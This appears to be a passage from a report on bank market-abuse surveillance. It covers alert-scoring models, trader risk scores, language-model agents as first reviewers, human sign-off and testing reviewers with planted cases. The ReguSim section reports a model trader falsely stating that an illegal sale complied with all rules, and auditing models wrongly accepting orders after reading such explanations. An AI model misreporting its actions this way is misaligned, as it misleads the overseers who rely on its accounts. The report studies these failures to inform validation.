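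Suppose analysts at the invented bank reported 50 of the 80 real cases and closed the other 30 because they found no link between the client and the company. The FCA has warned firms against this reasoning. A model trained on these decisions will give low scores to clients without a known link. When the bank tests the model on past reports, it might find 95% of them, or about 48 of 50. If it gives low scores to all 30 wrongly closed cases, it finds only 60% of the abuse (48 of 80), but the test result is still 95%.

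A model is likely to repeat mistakes that many analysts make in the same way, but random mistakes may not carry over. If tired analysts close a few real cases at random, those cases will still resemble the ones that other analysts reported, so the model may score them highly. A model can therefore be more consistent than the analysts whose decisions it was trained on.

Automatic closing can then make those mistakes permanent. If the bank records each closed alert as innocent and uses it to train the next model, that model will learn the first one's errors. To prevent this, the bank needs analysts to review a random sample of low-scoring alerts. A model's input features can cause a similar problem. The DNB model used the outcomes of a customer's previous alerts, so a launderer whom analysts had repeatedly cleared could look safer each time.

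Banks should at least keep records of the alerts they dismiss. Jullum and colleagues found that a model trained without them scored a reported alert above an unreported one 71% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained with them. Without examples of odd but acceptable transactions, the model gave many such transactions high scores. The researchers suggest that some banks may not store dismissed alerts because they seem unimportant.

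Activity that was never flagged is harder to deal with. The DNB study treated unflagged transactions as legitimate, which is nearly always correct because a random transaction is very unlikely to be laundering. But every reported transaction in the data had first raised an alert, so any type of laundering that the old rules always missed could appear only among the examples marked as legitimate. The model could not learn that it was suspicious, however many transactions the researchers added.

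*Searching for Smurfs* (2025) tests whether money launderers know a bank's alert thresholds. Launderers who knew them could keep their transactions just small enough to avoid an alert. The researchers found no sign of this in real data. They say this raises confidence in the monitoring but cannot prove that it works. Launderers may also escape detection without knowing the thresholds.

Labels can also arrive too late. Eddin and colleagues tested a feature based on random walks, in which software starts at an account and follows payments at random to measure how quickly it reaches an account already known to be suspicious. The feature improved detection by 13.4 percentage points when they assumed that analysts had settled every earlier case by the next day, but by at most 6.4 points with a more realistic delay of seven days. Counting an account's connections, which requires no labels, did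 better.

Market abuse models would have far fewer examples to learn from. The 17 banks in PwC's 2019 survey averaged about 54 STORs each a year from alerts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. At that rate, one bank would need 11 years to collect as many reports as the DNB model had for training, and both markets and detection rules would change over that time. A bank could instead use escalations as labels, since they are more common. But the model would then learn to predict which alerts first-level reviewers escalate, and an escalation is a weaker sign of abuse than a STOR.

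### Risk scores for individual traders

A bank can also score the trader behind an alert. If a trader has broken rules before, the bank might give that trader's alerts more attention than a colleague's. But in 1LoD's survey, 93% of firms did not use analysis of trader behaviour to filter their alerts, compared with 86% in 2024. The samples are small, so the difference may be only one firm.

Many surveillance heads think classifying people this way is unethical or would breach privacy law. 1LoD dismisses both concerns, arguing that banks already monitor staff more intrusively and that the GDPR makes exceptions for activity that could be illegal. But being allowed to look for illegal trading does not determine how much personal information a bank may use. A score based on past trades is easier to defend than one that includes personnel files.

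Risk scores can also be unfair. Suppose two traders break the rules equally often, but one has a higher score because of an old incident. Analysts read that trader's alerts carefully and find new breaches, which raise the score further. The bank closes the other trader's alerts automatically, so it finds nothing. After a few years, the first trader appears more dangerous in the records. Some features could also discriminate directly. The DNB model's features for customers included sex, age group and nationality, and a bank would struggle to justify using these to score its employees.

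Other surveillance heads doubt that trader scores work. One at a large American investment bank told 1LoD, "I'm pro the theory but dead against the practice right now." This person said that regulators and auditors were pushing for such scores but that the investment had produced no results. Another had seen individual successes but nothing that worked on a large scale.

One surveillance head reported the opposite. That person's bank built its own system, which combines trading, messages, earlier incidents on the desk, human resources records and other data into a score for each person. According to the surveillance head, the system helps the bank prioritise alerts and has revealed previously undetected abuse. 1LoD adds that such scores have highlighted serious personnel problems, which is hard to reconcile with its assurance that nobody suggests using them for human resources purposes. The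 bank published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the scores and how much from looking more closely at certain people.

Even a good score is safer for ordering alerts than for closing them. Suppose the riskiest tenth of traders account for a tenth of the invented bank's false alerts but 40% of its real cases. One in 32 of their alerts is real, compared with one in 187 for everyone else. It makes sense to read their alerts first, but if the bank closed all the others, it would miss 48 of its 80 real cases.

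Research on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, shows why a trading history may not identify an insider. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines a study by Gomez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million accounts on the betting site Polymarket. Gomez-Cram and colleagues replayed each account's history 10,000 times with random buying and selling decisions, and found that about 3% of accounts had profits too large to explain by luck. Such profits could come from inside information or from skill at predicting basketball. The test also required at least ten events per account, so it excluded anyone who used inside information only once.

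Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule for one-off insiders, which flagged 1,950 new accounts that bet heavily on a single event and then went quiet. One flagged account's profit matched, to the dollar, the sum in an American indictment of a soldier charged with trading on classified information. That is encouraging, but Nechepurenko notes that nobody has measured how many of the other flags are correct. Nechepurenko's paper recommends using account scores first, then a measure of how much information leaked into each market's price, and then human review.

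### Combining trades with messages

A trade alert and an alert on a message about the same trade are much stronger evidence together than either is alone. Vendors sell systems that combine the two kinds of data before raising an alert, but none of the banks in 1LoD's survey had one in production. Nearly half had not linked any of their surveillance controls, and 59% said they neither had nor needed integrated monitoring of trades and messages.

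In the earlier example of a large bank, a trade alert raised the odds of abuse to 1 to 556. Suppose the software also flags a message from the same trader that mentions the same share, and that this happens 50 times as often in abusive cases as in innocent ones. If the two signals are independent, the odds rise to about 1 to 11, or one real case in every 12 such alerts.

The gain depends on matching the right message to the trade. The global bank that gave 1LoD its estimate expected 650,000 message alerts a year. If it monitored 10,000 people on 220 working days, each person would average 0.3 a day. If message alerts were spread randomly, about a quarter of innocent trade alerts would coincide with one from the same person on the same day. Even if 80% of abusive trades also coincided with a message alert, a match would only triple the odds of abuse, to about 1 to 180. This may be what one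 global head of surveillance meant by warning that combining different systems leaves banks in "a sea of noise".

Identifying the right message is difficult because trade records have fixed fields for price and size, while a trader may refer to a share by a nickname or not name it at all. Some banks also lack an identifier that reliably connects a person's trades, chats and calls. 1LoD's respondents added that matching everything before raising alerts would slow down both kinds of surveillance, so most want to improve each system separately first.

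Detecting front-running is one of the better uses for combined trading and message data, because a chat may contain evidence that the trader knew about a client's order. Combining the data would help much less with an outside client who got a tip on a private phone, since the bank has no message to match to the trade. A bank that required both a suspicious trade and a suspicious message before raising an alert would miss that client.

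### Dividing cases between a model and analysts

A fixed cut-off depends only on the model's score, not on whether the available analysts would do better on a particular alert. In "learning to defer" methods, estimates of the model's chance of error and each analyst's are used to assign the alert.

Suppose two analysts each have time for one more alert today, and three alerts are waiting. The table gives invented figures for the expected cost of mistakes, which is the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by what that decision would cost the bank.

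| Alert | Model decides | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought before a takeover | £1,000 | £100 | £300 |
| Options bought before a takeover | £1,200 | £200 | £900 |
| Pension fund's index purchase | £10 | £5 | £5 |

If the bank takes the alerts in order and gives each to the best person available, Analyst A gets the shares alert, Analyst B gets the options alert and the model closes the last one, at an expected cost of £1,010. Swapping the two analysts lowers the expected cost to £510, because Analyst A is better at both but has a much larger advantage on options. The bank can find this arrangement only by considering all the alerts and both analysts' capacity together.

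Alves and colleagues developed a method of this kind for fraud detection. It learns how likely each analyst is to make a mistake on a given case, then assigns the whole batch to minimise the total cost without exceeding anyone's workload. They tested it with simulated analysts, so the results do not show how well it would predict real analysts' mistakes.

Matching alerts to analysts by their measured error rates would be hard in market abuse surveillance. A retailer can usually compare its analysts' decisions with what happened, but a bank seldom can, and its trade reviewers see very few reportable cases. Estimating how often one analyst misses insider dealing in options could take longer than most analysts stay in the job. A bank could still match alerts to analysts by their market knowledge, but it would have to rely on a manager's judgement instead of measured error rates.

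## Language models as first reviewers

A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write, can score an alert, search the client's records, read news about the company and draft the note that closes the alert. Some banks, mostly mid-sized ones, have begun buying services that replace first-level reviewers with such software, but most banks are still experimenting. The published tests are small or artificial, and vendors report how many alerts their software eliminated but not how many of those alerts involved real abuse.

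### From alert to recommendation

An agent is a language model that can use other software over several steps. It generates a search request, ordinary software runs the search, and the model uses the result to determine the next search. According to 1LoD, agents can gather records from several systems, put an alert in context, draft an account of the activity and do initial quality checks on that draft.

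With the alert on the dentist who bought shares two days before a takeover, an agent might work like this:

1. It receives the client's name, the trade, the price move and the announcement, along with the bank's instructions for insider-dealing alerts.
2. It requests the dentist's trades over the past year, a transcript of the call that placed the order, the account-opening form and recent news about the company.
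3. It condenses these into a few lines. The dentist bought shares in small companies in nine of the past twelve months, a newspaper reported the takeover talks on Monday, and nobody at the same address traded.
4. It drafts a reason for closing the alert, citing the newspaper report and the trading history.
5. It recommends closing the alert. If the dentist had sold index funds to pay for the shares and no newspaper had mentioned the company, it should recommend passing the alert to the senior investigator.
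6. The same model, or another one, compares the draft with the records.

A mistake at any step can carry through to the recommendation. If the bank has no transcript of the call, the search returns nothing, and the agent may write that the dentist's calls contained nothing suspicious. If Monday's article was about another company with a similar name, the draft gives a false reason that looks sound. A bank that cannot reliably connect a person's trades, chats and calls may also give the agent somebody else's records.

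Language models are better suited to reviewing alerts about messages than alerts about trades. RegTech Analyst's *Why legacy surveillance tools are failing compliance teams* gives the example of a word list that flags a chat about baseball because someone mentions "stealing bases". A model can tell from the surrounding sentences that the phrase is about baseball. 1LoD reports that most early agents work on messages and calls, because they handle language better than numerical trading data. The dentist's alert falls somewhere in between, because it began with a trade but reviewing it is mostly reading. A spoofing alert would be harder, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the order book.

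### Assisting, closing or replacing

How much a mistake matters depends on what the bank lets the agent do. The table uses the global bank's estimate of 65,000 trade alerts a year. The split in the middle row is invented.

| Arrangement | Alerts a person reads | What could catch a wrongly closed alert |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prepares the file and an analyst decides | All 65,000 | The analyst |
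| The agent closes alerts and people check a sample | 15,000, plus a sample of the 50,000 closed | The sample, if it includes the alert |
| The agent does all first-level review | Only the alerts it escalates | A later alert or a tip from someone else |

Sampling provides less protection than it seems. Suppose ten of the 50,000 closed alerts were real cases and the bank rechecks 5% of what the agent closed. That is 2,500 alerts, or 1,250 hours of work at half an hour each. The sample still has a 60% chance of containing none of the ten, and if it does contain one, the person rechecking it has to recognise it.

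Vendors usually provide the services that replace first-level reviewers, and some combine agents with their own human specialists. 1LoD expects these services to appeal first to smaller banks and to investment firms. The head of trade surveillance at one large American investment bank said, "We would absolutely never do that", calling it a loss of control over a core process, and doubted that auditors and regulators would accept it. The EU's limits on what outside providers may do, described earlier, give some grounds for that doubt.

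### Who uses them

1LoD's 2026 survey asked how far banks had progressed with AI of any kind, so its figures are an upper limit on the use of language models to review alerts.

| Type of surveillance | Fully embedded | Building or piloting | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 8% | 70% | about a quarter |
| Voice | 9% | 68% | about a quarter |
| Trades | 0% | 56% | 44% |

Almost all of the 56% for trades are pilots, with only 4% of firms in full build. The 8% for written messages probably represents two firms. A global head of surveillance at a European bank described "multiple AI initiatives running, but very few that you would call truly operational".

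A separate question, more relevant here, was about generative AI assistants for analysts. Only 7% of firms had one in their surveillance platform, while 78% wanted one. These figures are hard to reconcile with 1LoD's remark that language models are "already old hat" at the leading banks, where analysts use them every day to summarise alerts and draft narratives. There may be very few leading banks. Analysts may also be using general tools such as Microsoft Copilot, which would not count as part of the surveillance platform.

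Firms do not appear to be planning a mass replacement of reviewers. About a quarter expected their surveillance headcount to fall over the next year, a quarter expected it to rise, and the rest expected no change. Those expecting a fall were nearly all global banks that had already spent heavily on technology.

Outside surveillance, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported that large American banks were assigning agents work in trading, treasury and wealth management. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advised treating banks' claims of AI adoption skeptically, partly because AI adoption has no clear definition. The same caution applies to surveillance, where "using AI" can mean anything from an analyst pasting a chat into Copilot to an agent closing thousands of alerts.

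### Claims and small tests

RegTech Analyst gives further results from Saifr's survey of 16 firms. Firms using language models reported 30% to 40% fewer false positives, or more. One institution's alerts fell from 900,000 to 16,000. Some firms were testing closing low-risk alerts in bulk.

The article gives no figure for missed cases, so the fall from 900,000 alerts to 16,000 is little evidence of quality. Deleting 884,000 alerts at random would reduce the volume just as much and lose about 98% of the real cases. The article also doesn't make clear whether the model closed existing alerts or replaced the word lists that produced them.

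Payment Expert (2024) reported that Nasdaq had cut investigation time by 33% and improved overall outcomes in tests of a language-model tool for market abuse investigations. Nasdaq's claim has a similar weakness, since the time saved might come from the tool finding the right records sooner or from investigators reading fewer of them.

In *How London Stock Exchange Group is detecting market abuse*, published by the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), Kellaway and Withanawasam describe a prototype for one step of insider-dealing review, deciding whether a company announcement was likely to move the share price. Buying shares just before an announcement is much less suspicious if the announcement was trivial, so a model that wrongly classified important news as trivial could lead an analyst to dismiss a real case.

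LSEG collected about 250,000 announcements from six months of 2023 and chose 110 that covered the main categories of news. Its surveillance analysts rated each one from 1 to 9, and LSEG grouped the ratings into "not sensitive", "hard to determine" and "sensitive". It then asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, two separate questions about each announcement. One was whether the news was price-sensitive, and the other was whether it was not. The system classified an announcement as non-sensitive only if both answers supported that classification. If the answers conflicted, or neither was definite, the system sent the announcement to a person.

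The main results were 100% precision on non-sensitive news and 100% recall on price-sensitive news. The precision figure is based on six announcements, and a tool that was right 61% of the time would still get all six right about once in 20 attempts. The recall figure is stronger because the model cleared none of the 64 announcements that analysts had rated as sensitive or hard to determine.

The prototype was safe partly because it cleared few announcements. If analysts rated the other 46 as not sensitive, the model cleared only six of them and left 40 for a person to read. LSEG refined its instructions to the model by comparing the model's answers with the analysts' ratings. If it used the same 110 announcements for both this refinement and the final score, the model would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

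Kellaway and Withanawasam call LSEG's surveillance system a prototype and list running it live, alongside the manual process, as a next step. Instructor (2025), which makes a software library that LSEG used, overstated the system's status when it announced that LSEG had deployed the library "in production" to power it.

### An auditor that reads the trader's excuse

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative numbers, although all of its trading is simulated. The researchers first had language models trade in an artificial market with fixed rules, such as a ban on selling shares bought the same day. Each model submitted an order and explained why the order complied, and ordinary software accepted or rejected it.

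The explanations were not always reliable. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, above the market's 10% daily limit. It still tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

Luo and colleagues took 256 of that model's orders, half of which the software had rejected, and asked four other models to judge whether each order was acceptable. The four were Anthropic's Claude Fable, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two Chinese models. The table shows the share of rejected orders that each model wrongly accepted, an error roughly equivalent to closing an alert on real abuse.

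| Auditing model | Order, account and rules | Plus the trader's explanation | Plus explanation and an instruction to check | Plus explanation and the software's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.25% | 14.84% | 1.56% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |

Claude Fable wrongly accepted eight of the 128 orders it should have rejected when it saw only the facts, and 19 when it also saw the trader's reasoning and statement of compliance. When explicitly told to check the order, it accepted two. It approved all 128 acceptable orders in each of these three conditions. For the other three models, neither the trader's explanation nor the instruction to check made a clear difference.

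No model was given the checking instruction without the explanation, so the experiment does not show whether hiding the explanation would have helped a model that was already checking carefully. The last column shows that most models made almost no mistakes once they were shown the software's decision, so a bank should let ordinary software do any check that amounts to arithmetic. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still accepted about one in seven rejected orders, even when it was shown the rejection.

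This task is quite different from reviewing a real alert. Ordinary software could work out whether each order broke a written rule, but whether the dentist had inside information depends on facts that may not be in any record. The explanations also came from a model that was not trying to fool the auditor, whereas a guilty trader would be. The finding is most relevant to investigators who ask a trader for a reason, and to banks that use one model to check another's draft.

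In a second experiment, closer to detection, Luo and colleagues showed the same four models 900 marked orders or trades, each with up to four records on either side, and asked whether the marked one was part of a manipulation such as spoofing. Half of the marked records were. The simplest comparison method was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features. Luo and colleagues trained it on 900 labelled examples, while the language models were given none.

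The next table applies approximate error rates from that test to the invented bank with 10,000 alerts, of which 80 are real.

| Reviewer | Real cases escalated | False alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 60 of 80 | about 2,480 of 9,920 |
| Kimi K3 | 73 of 80 | about 6,190 of 9,920 |
| Logistic regression | 72 of 80 | about 950 of 9,920 |

Claude Fable would close about 7,440 false alerts and 20 real ones out of the 10,000. At the earlier costs of £10 per review and an average of £20,000 per miss, the bank would save about £74,000 on reviews but lose £400,000 on misses. Claude Fable would also overwhelm the senior investigators by escalating more than 2,500 alerts, whereas they would receive no more than two at the escalation rate in PwC's newer survey.

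These figures probably understate what an agent could do with a real alert, because the models in the test saw at most nine records, could not look anything up, and had no examples to learn from. But logistic regression used only the same visible records, so those records did contain useful clues. A bank with enough labelled cases may do better using a simple statistical model to find patterns in orders and prices, and a language model for the reading and writing.

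### Why validation is hard

Banks have teams that test statistical models before use, but 37% of firms told 1LoD that validating complex language models was among their biggest difficulties. A fixed rule is easy to test because it always gives the same result for the same trade. A language model may give different answers for the same alert, and a bank cannot point to a threshold that explains the difference.

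Small changes in presentation can also affect the models' scores. In the manipulation test, some accounts originally had names that hinted at their role. When Luo and colleagues replaced these with neutral labels, the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. Rewording and reordering the instructions, with the evidence unchanged, lowered Claude Fable's score by 8.1 points in one version and raised it by 1.9 in another.

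A bank could run similar tests on its own agent by submitting the same alert ten times, or by changing "pension fund" to "client 4471", and checking whether the recommendation changes. These tests can reveal inconsistency but not whether the agent is right, since an agent that closed every alert would also be consistent.

To measure missed cases, the bank needs alerts that it knows to be real. To be 95% confident that the agent wrongly closes no more than one real case in 20, it would have to run 59 such cases through the agent without a mistake. Banks in PwC's 2019 survey averaged about 54 STORs a year, and those were only suspected cases that people had already recognised. Published cases such as Bidstack could add to the number, but a language model may have been trained on text that gives their outcomes.

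Banks may also have to repeat the validation. Firms told 1LoD that AI models change too quickly for their approval procedures, and Luo and colleagues warn that future versions of the services they tested may behave differently. If a vendor replaces the model behind its agent every few months, a bank could finish validating one version just as the next arrives.

Mark Pell, LSEG's head of quantitative analytics, describes explainability as linking a model's inputs clearly to its outputs and testing it on both ordinary and unusual cases before use (LSEG interview with Karunatilleke, Pell and Stancliffe Bird). A language model always produces an explanation, which can make linking inputs to outputs seem easier than it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, explained its illegal sale fluently. A written reason needs checking against the records, and it does not show how the model reached its answer.

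### What a good summary does to the person reading it

A summary can strengthen the analyst's check by providing information the analyst had no time to find. An analyst with three minutes for a message alert can read a five-line summary of a week of chats, but not the chats themselves. If an agent spends two minutes collecting the dentist's trades, calls and connections, the analyst can spend the half hour deciding what they mean.

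A language model's first review can also weaken the human check. The analyst sees what the agent selected, so a fact it left out is as hidden as a trade that never raised an alert. A confident recommendation also increases the risk of automation bias. A polished note used to be at least weak evidence that somebody had looked at the case, because a person had to find a reason and write it down. It no longer is when software can write a plausible reason for any decision in seconds.

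The effect depends on what the analyst does with the summary. Suppose 100 alerts concern real abuse and the analyst, working alone, would recognise 70 of them. The table shows how many the bank would escalate with an agent's help if the analyst and the agent make mistakes independently and the analyst never overrules a correct escalation.

| | Agent recognises 80 | Agent recognises 60 |
|---|---|---|
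| Analyst follows the recommendation | 80 | 60 |
| Analyst goes back to the records | 94 | 88 |

An analyst who just follows the agent does better than before if the agent is the better judge, and worse if it is not. A bank that has not managed to validate its agent does not know which case applies. Checking the records improves the result in both cases, but it takes up time that the bank bought the agent to save.

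Some designs make it easier for analysts to go back to the records. The agent could link every statement to its source and list the searches that returned nothing, so that analysts can tell "no suspicious calls" from "no calls found". It could set out the best case for escalating as well as for closing. The bank could also hide the recommendation until the analyst has recorded a first opinion. Claude Fable improved when told to check, which suggests that explicit instructions can help a model, but this isn't evidence that they help a tired person.

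### Whether a person should sign off

1LoD objects to requiring human sign-off, arguing that if people must oversee a tool that works far faster than they do, this "simply moves the bottleneck one step further down the process". It also finds the requirement strange in an era of autonomous weapons, though lax oversight of weapons would hardly justify lax oversight of banks. The FCA's Richard Littlechild, by contrast, sees technology as an aid to human judgement, not a substitute for it.

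The bottleneck argument is only partly right. In the earlier example, 65,000 trade alerts at 30 minutes each kept 20 reviewers busy. If an agent gathers the records and a reviewer needs only 12 minutes to check them, eight reviewers are enough and the bottleneck shrinks. If the reviewer has to repeat the whole search, the bottleneck only moves to checking the agent's work. A 30-second check would remove the bottleneck, but the reviewer would have to skip most of the checking.

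The regulator's case also has gaps. In the speech *Composing the future*, Holland (2025), the FCA's director of market oversight, called a human in the loop "essential" because a machine may not recognise behaviour an analyst would know to be deceptive, and because it will try to maximise profit. The concern about profit fits a trading algorithm much better than an alert reviewer, which has no profits to maximise. Missed deception is a relevant concern, but the fraud experiments described earlier show that experienced analysts miss a lot of it too. Holland's point that firms remain responsible for their models is harder to dispute.

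Pell expects people to keep the final judgement, especially in dealings with regulators, and surveillance systems to keep the "four-eyes" check, in which two people look at a decision. LSEG sells trade surveillance software to banks, as Markets Media reports, so it has a reason to reassure cautious customers. When an agent does the first review, only one person looks at the alert if a single analyst signs it off, and no one does if the agent closes it by itself.

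The FCA does not insist on human involvement everywhere. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told traders in *Renaissance at market speed* (2026) that "at market speed, you can't have a human approving every decision". He was referring to trading, where a decision may take less than a second. A reviewer usually opens an alert the next day, so speed is a much weaker reason for leaving people out of surveillance. Cost is a stronger reason, especially for message alerts, which are numerous and rarely lead to anything.

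Following the cost inequality, a bank could therefore set different rules for different alerts. An agent might close the alert on the baseball chat by itself, subject to sampling, while an analyst decides every alert on a purchase before a takeover. Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, noted that speakers at a Bloomberg event had stressed keeping a human in the loop, and asked how long that would last. For trade alerts, it should depend on whether anyone can show how many real cases the agents mistakenly close.

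Regulators are also considering agents for their own work. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), Rathi said the FCA was exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, alongside its supervisors' judgement. In October, EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* reported his suggestion that agents could help staff review cases while specialists still made the difficult judgements. According to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*, the CFTC's chairman said the agency was also building AI to police markets.

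PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the FCA also plans to use generative AI to sort the information that firms send it. It may need to if firms use agents to draft their STORs. The work of writing a detailed STOR has probably discouraged defensive reporting, and an agent that can draft one in minutes removes much of that work. A bank that fears a fine for not reporting might then report its doubtful cases too, and leave the FCA's software to sort them.

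## Testing the reviewers and the detection system

A bank can measure what its reviewers miss by giving them alerts whose correct outcome it already knows. It can test its software by running known examples of abuse through the rules. To find real cases that were missed, it can recheck closed alerts and sample activity that raised no alerts. Most of these tests are affordable, but they reveal problems much more easily than they rule them out.

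### Planted cases

Airports have planted test cases for many years. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the pictures of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who notices the item presses a button and learns at once that it was artificial. The system records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

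Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items, so the scores are informative. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images, so a screener who scores 90% may not catch 90% of real threats.

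One reason may be that planted images can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate a sample, and 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation. Scores at Buser's airport also rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had just seen the same images too often.

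A bank would have to fake more than an airport does to test its reviewers. It could take an old insider-dealing case, change the names, dates and amounts, and add the result to the overnight alert queue. But a good reviewer will look up the client's past trades and calls, so the invented client needs a plausible history in several systems. Someone outside the review team also has to keep a list of the planted alerts and intercept any that reviewers escalate. Otherwise, the bank might send the regulator a STOR about an invented client.

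Even so, the test takes little time. Suppose a bank plants 100 cases a year among the 65,000 trade alerts in the earlier example, and its 20 reviewers escalate 70 of them. The team's true detection rate for such cases is then probably between 60% and 78%. If each case takes four hours to build and half an hour to review, the test takes 450 hours a year, equal to about 1.4% of the reviewers' working time.

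Scoring individual reviewers requires many more cases, because a few unusually hard ones can distort a small sample. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough indication. For a score that could justify a consequence such as compulsory training, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences and the rest is chance. Reaching that reliability took 214 images on average. If cases were planted at the airport's rate of 2.9%, a trade reviewer with 3,250 alerts a year would see about 94 of them a year and would need more than two years to reach 214. A message reviewer with ten times as many alerts would reach 214 in about 12 weeks.

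A bank cannot judge reviewers only by how many planted cases they miss, because a reviewer who escalated every alert would miss none. It also needs to track how many false alerts each reviewer escalates.

Planted cases may also improve detection by making rare targets seem less rare. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images. Adding 50 images with known targets and feedback, either in one block or spread through the task, increased the share of ordinary targets they found without a noticeable rise in false alarms. When other participants searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted images, and detection of a letter that never appeared in them improved little. A bank that planted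 only cases of insider dealing in shares might therefore make its reviewers better at spotting insider dealing but do little to help them spot manipulation of a commodity benchmark.

Feedback helped too, especially with the letter that appeared less often in the planted images. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted item. They recommend regular covert tests as well.

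No bank appears to have published results from planting test cases in a market abuse alert queue, though some may run such tests privately. A bank that uses a language model for first reviews could test the model on the same cases.

### Known cases for the software

The nearest published example from finance is a test of sanctions screening software, not of people. This software compares the names of customers and payees with lists of people and companies that banks must not deal with. According to UK Finance's *New data driven approach utilising supervisory technology*, the FCA began testing these systems in 2022 by having firms run an artificial data set through them.

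A-Team Insight reports that sanctions screening systems identified the right party in only 90% of tests where the name matched the list exactly, and in 75% where the spelling varied slightly. Some systems excluded single-word names, and others could not handle very long ones. Some firms had to ask their vendors why a name had raised no alert. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) lists better practice at other firms, such as retesting after each change to the list or matching method and tracing the cause of every failure.

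Sanctions screening is easy to test this way because a name is either on the list or not. A similar test for market abuse would need a realistic set of orders with spoofing and insider dealing hidden among them. The FCA's *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report* (2026) describes a comparable data set that the FCA built for money laundering, with laundering patterns embedded in artificial data. It also discusses the difficulty of making such data realistic while protecting privacy. A summary by the law firm TLT, *FCA Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report*, stresses that firms must still test their systems in real conditions.

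Firms at the Thought Networks roundtable said that software products often performed differently on live data than in trials on artificial data, and that some vendors promised to cut false positives by as much as 70–80%. Artificial data also contain only the kinds of abuse that their designers thought of.

In 2023 the FCA looked at how nine investment banks tested their models for detecting front-running of client orders. Most had formal procedures and ran some kind of test each year, while the rest had a partly formal process or none. The FCA distinguished four kinds of test. The table applies them to a rule that raises an alert when a trader buys a share for the bank shortly before executing a client's large order. The examples are invented.

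| Test | Question | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Are the settings right? | The rule covers the five minutes before the client's order, but traders often know of orders an hour ahead |
| Logic | Does the rule describe the abuse? | It ignores a trader who buys options on the share instead |
| Code | Does the software do what the rule says? | It compares times in London with times in New York |
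| Data | Do all the orders arrive? | Orders from one trading desk are missing |

About half of the banks concentrated on calibration, and banks often tested it more frequently than the other three areas. This is understandable because markets change more often than code, but the faults at Firms A, B and C were in the data and the code.

Testing code requires some imagination. To expose Firm B's mistake, the tester had to think of a bond that rose in price on a day when the firm did not trade it. Once a bank has built such a case, it can rerun it after every software update with almost no extra work.

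With annual testing, a new fault can also go unnoticed for up to a year. A bank could supplement the annual test with a daily dummy trade that should raise an alert, so that a missing alert would reveal a broken feed or rule by the next morning. The FCA asked firms to consider whether light, frequent tests or occasional deep ones suited them better. It also warned that some firms had so many layers of approval that they were slow to fix the problems they found. The FCA acknowledges that its findings are limited to nine firms and one type of alert.

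### Rechecking closed alerts

Planted cases show how reviewers handle abuse that the bank invented or already knew about. To find out what reviewers miss in practice, the bank has to recheck alerts they closed.

The second review should be blind, meaning that the second reviewer does not see the first one's decision or notes. Someone who knows that a colleague has closed an alert will probably expect to agree. The bank should also mix in some alerts that the first reviewer escalated, so that the second reviewer cannot guess the first decision. If the two disagree, a senior investigator decides. A blind review takes about as much work as the original one, because the second reviewer has to collect the evidence again.

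The greater difficulty is the size of the sample. Suppose a share *p* of closed alerts are real cases. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing, known as the 95% upper bound. For small values of *p*, it is close to

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

If a bank rechecks 3,000 closed alerts and finds no real case, the upper bound is therefore 1 in 1,000. The large bank in the earlier example closes about 500,000 alerts a year, so up to 500 of them could still be real cases. Only 900 of its alerts were real in total. After 1,500 hours of rechecking, nearly a full working year for one person, the bank could not rule out that its reviewers had missed more than half of the real cases.

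| Upper bound | Alerts to recheck, with no real case among them | Hours at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 |

Reviewing the alerts in the last row would occupy about 90 people for a year. The table's figures also hold only if the second reviewers recognise every real case. If they miss 30%, the 3,000 alerts support an upper bound of only about 1 in 700.

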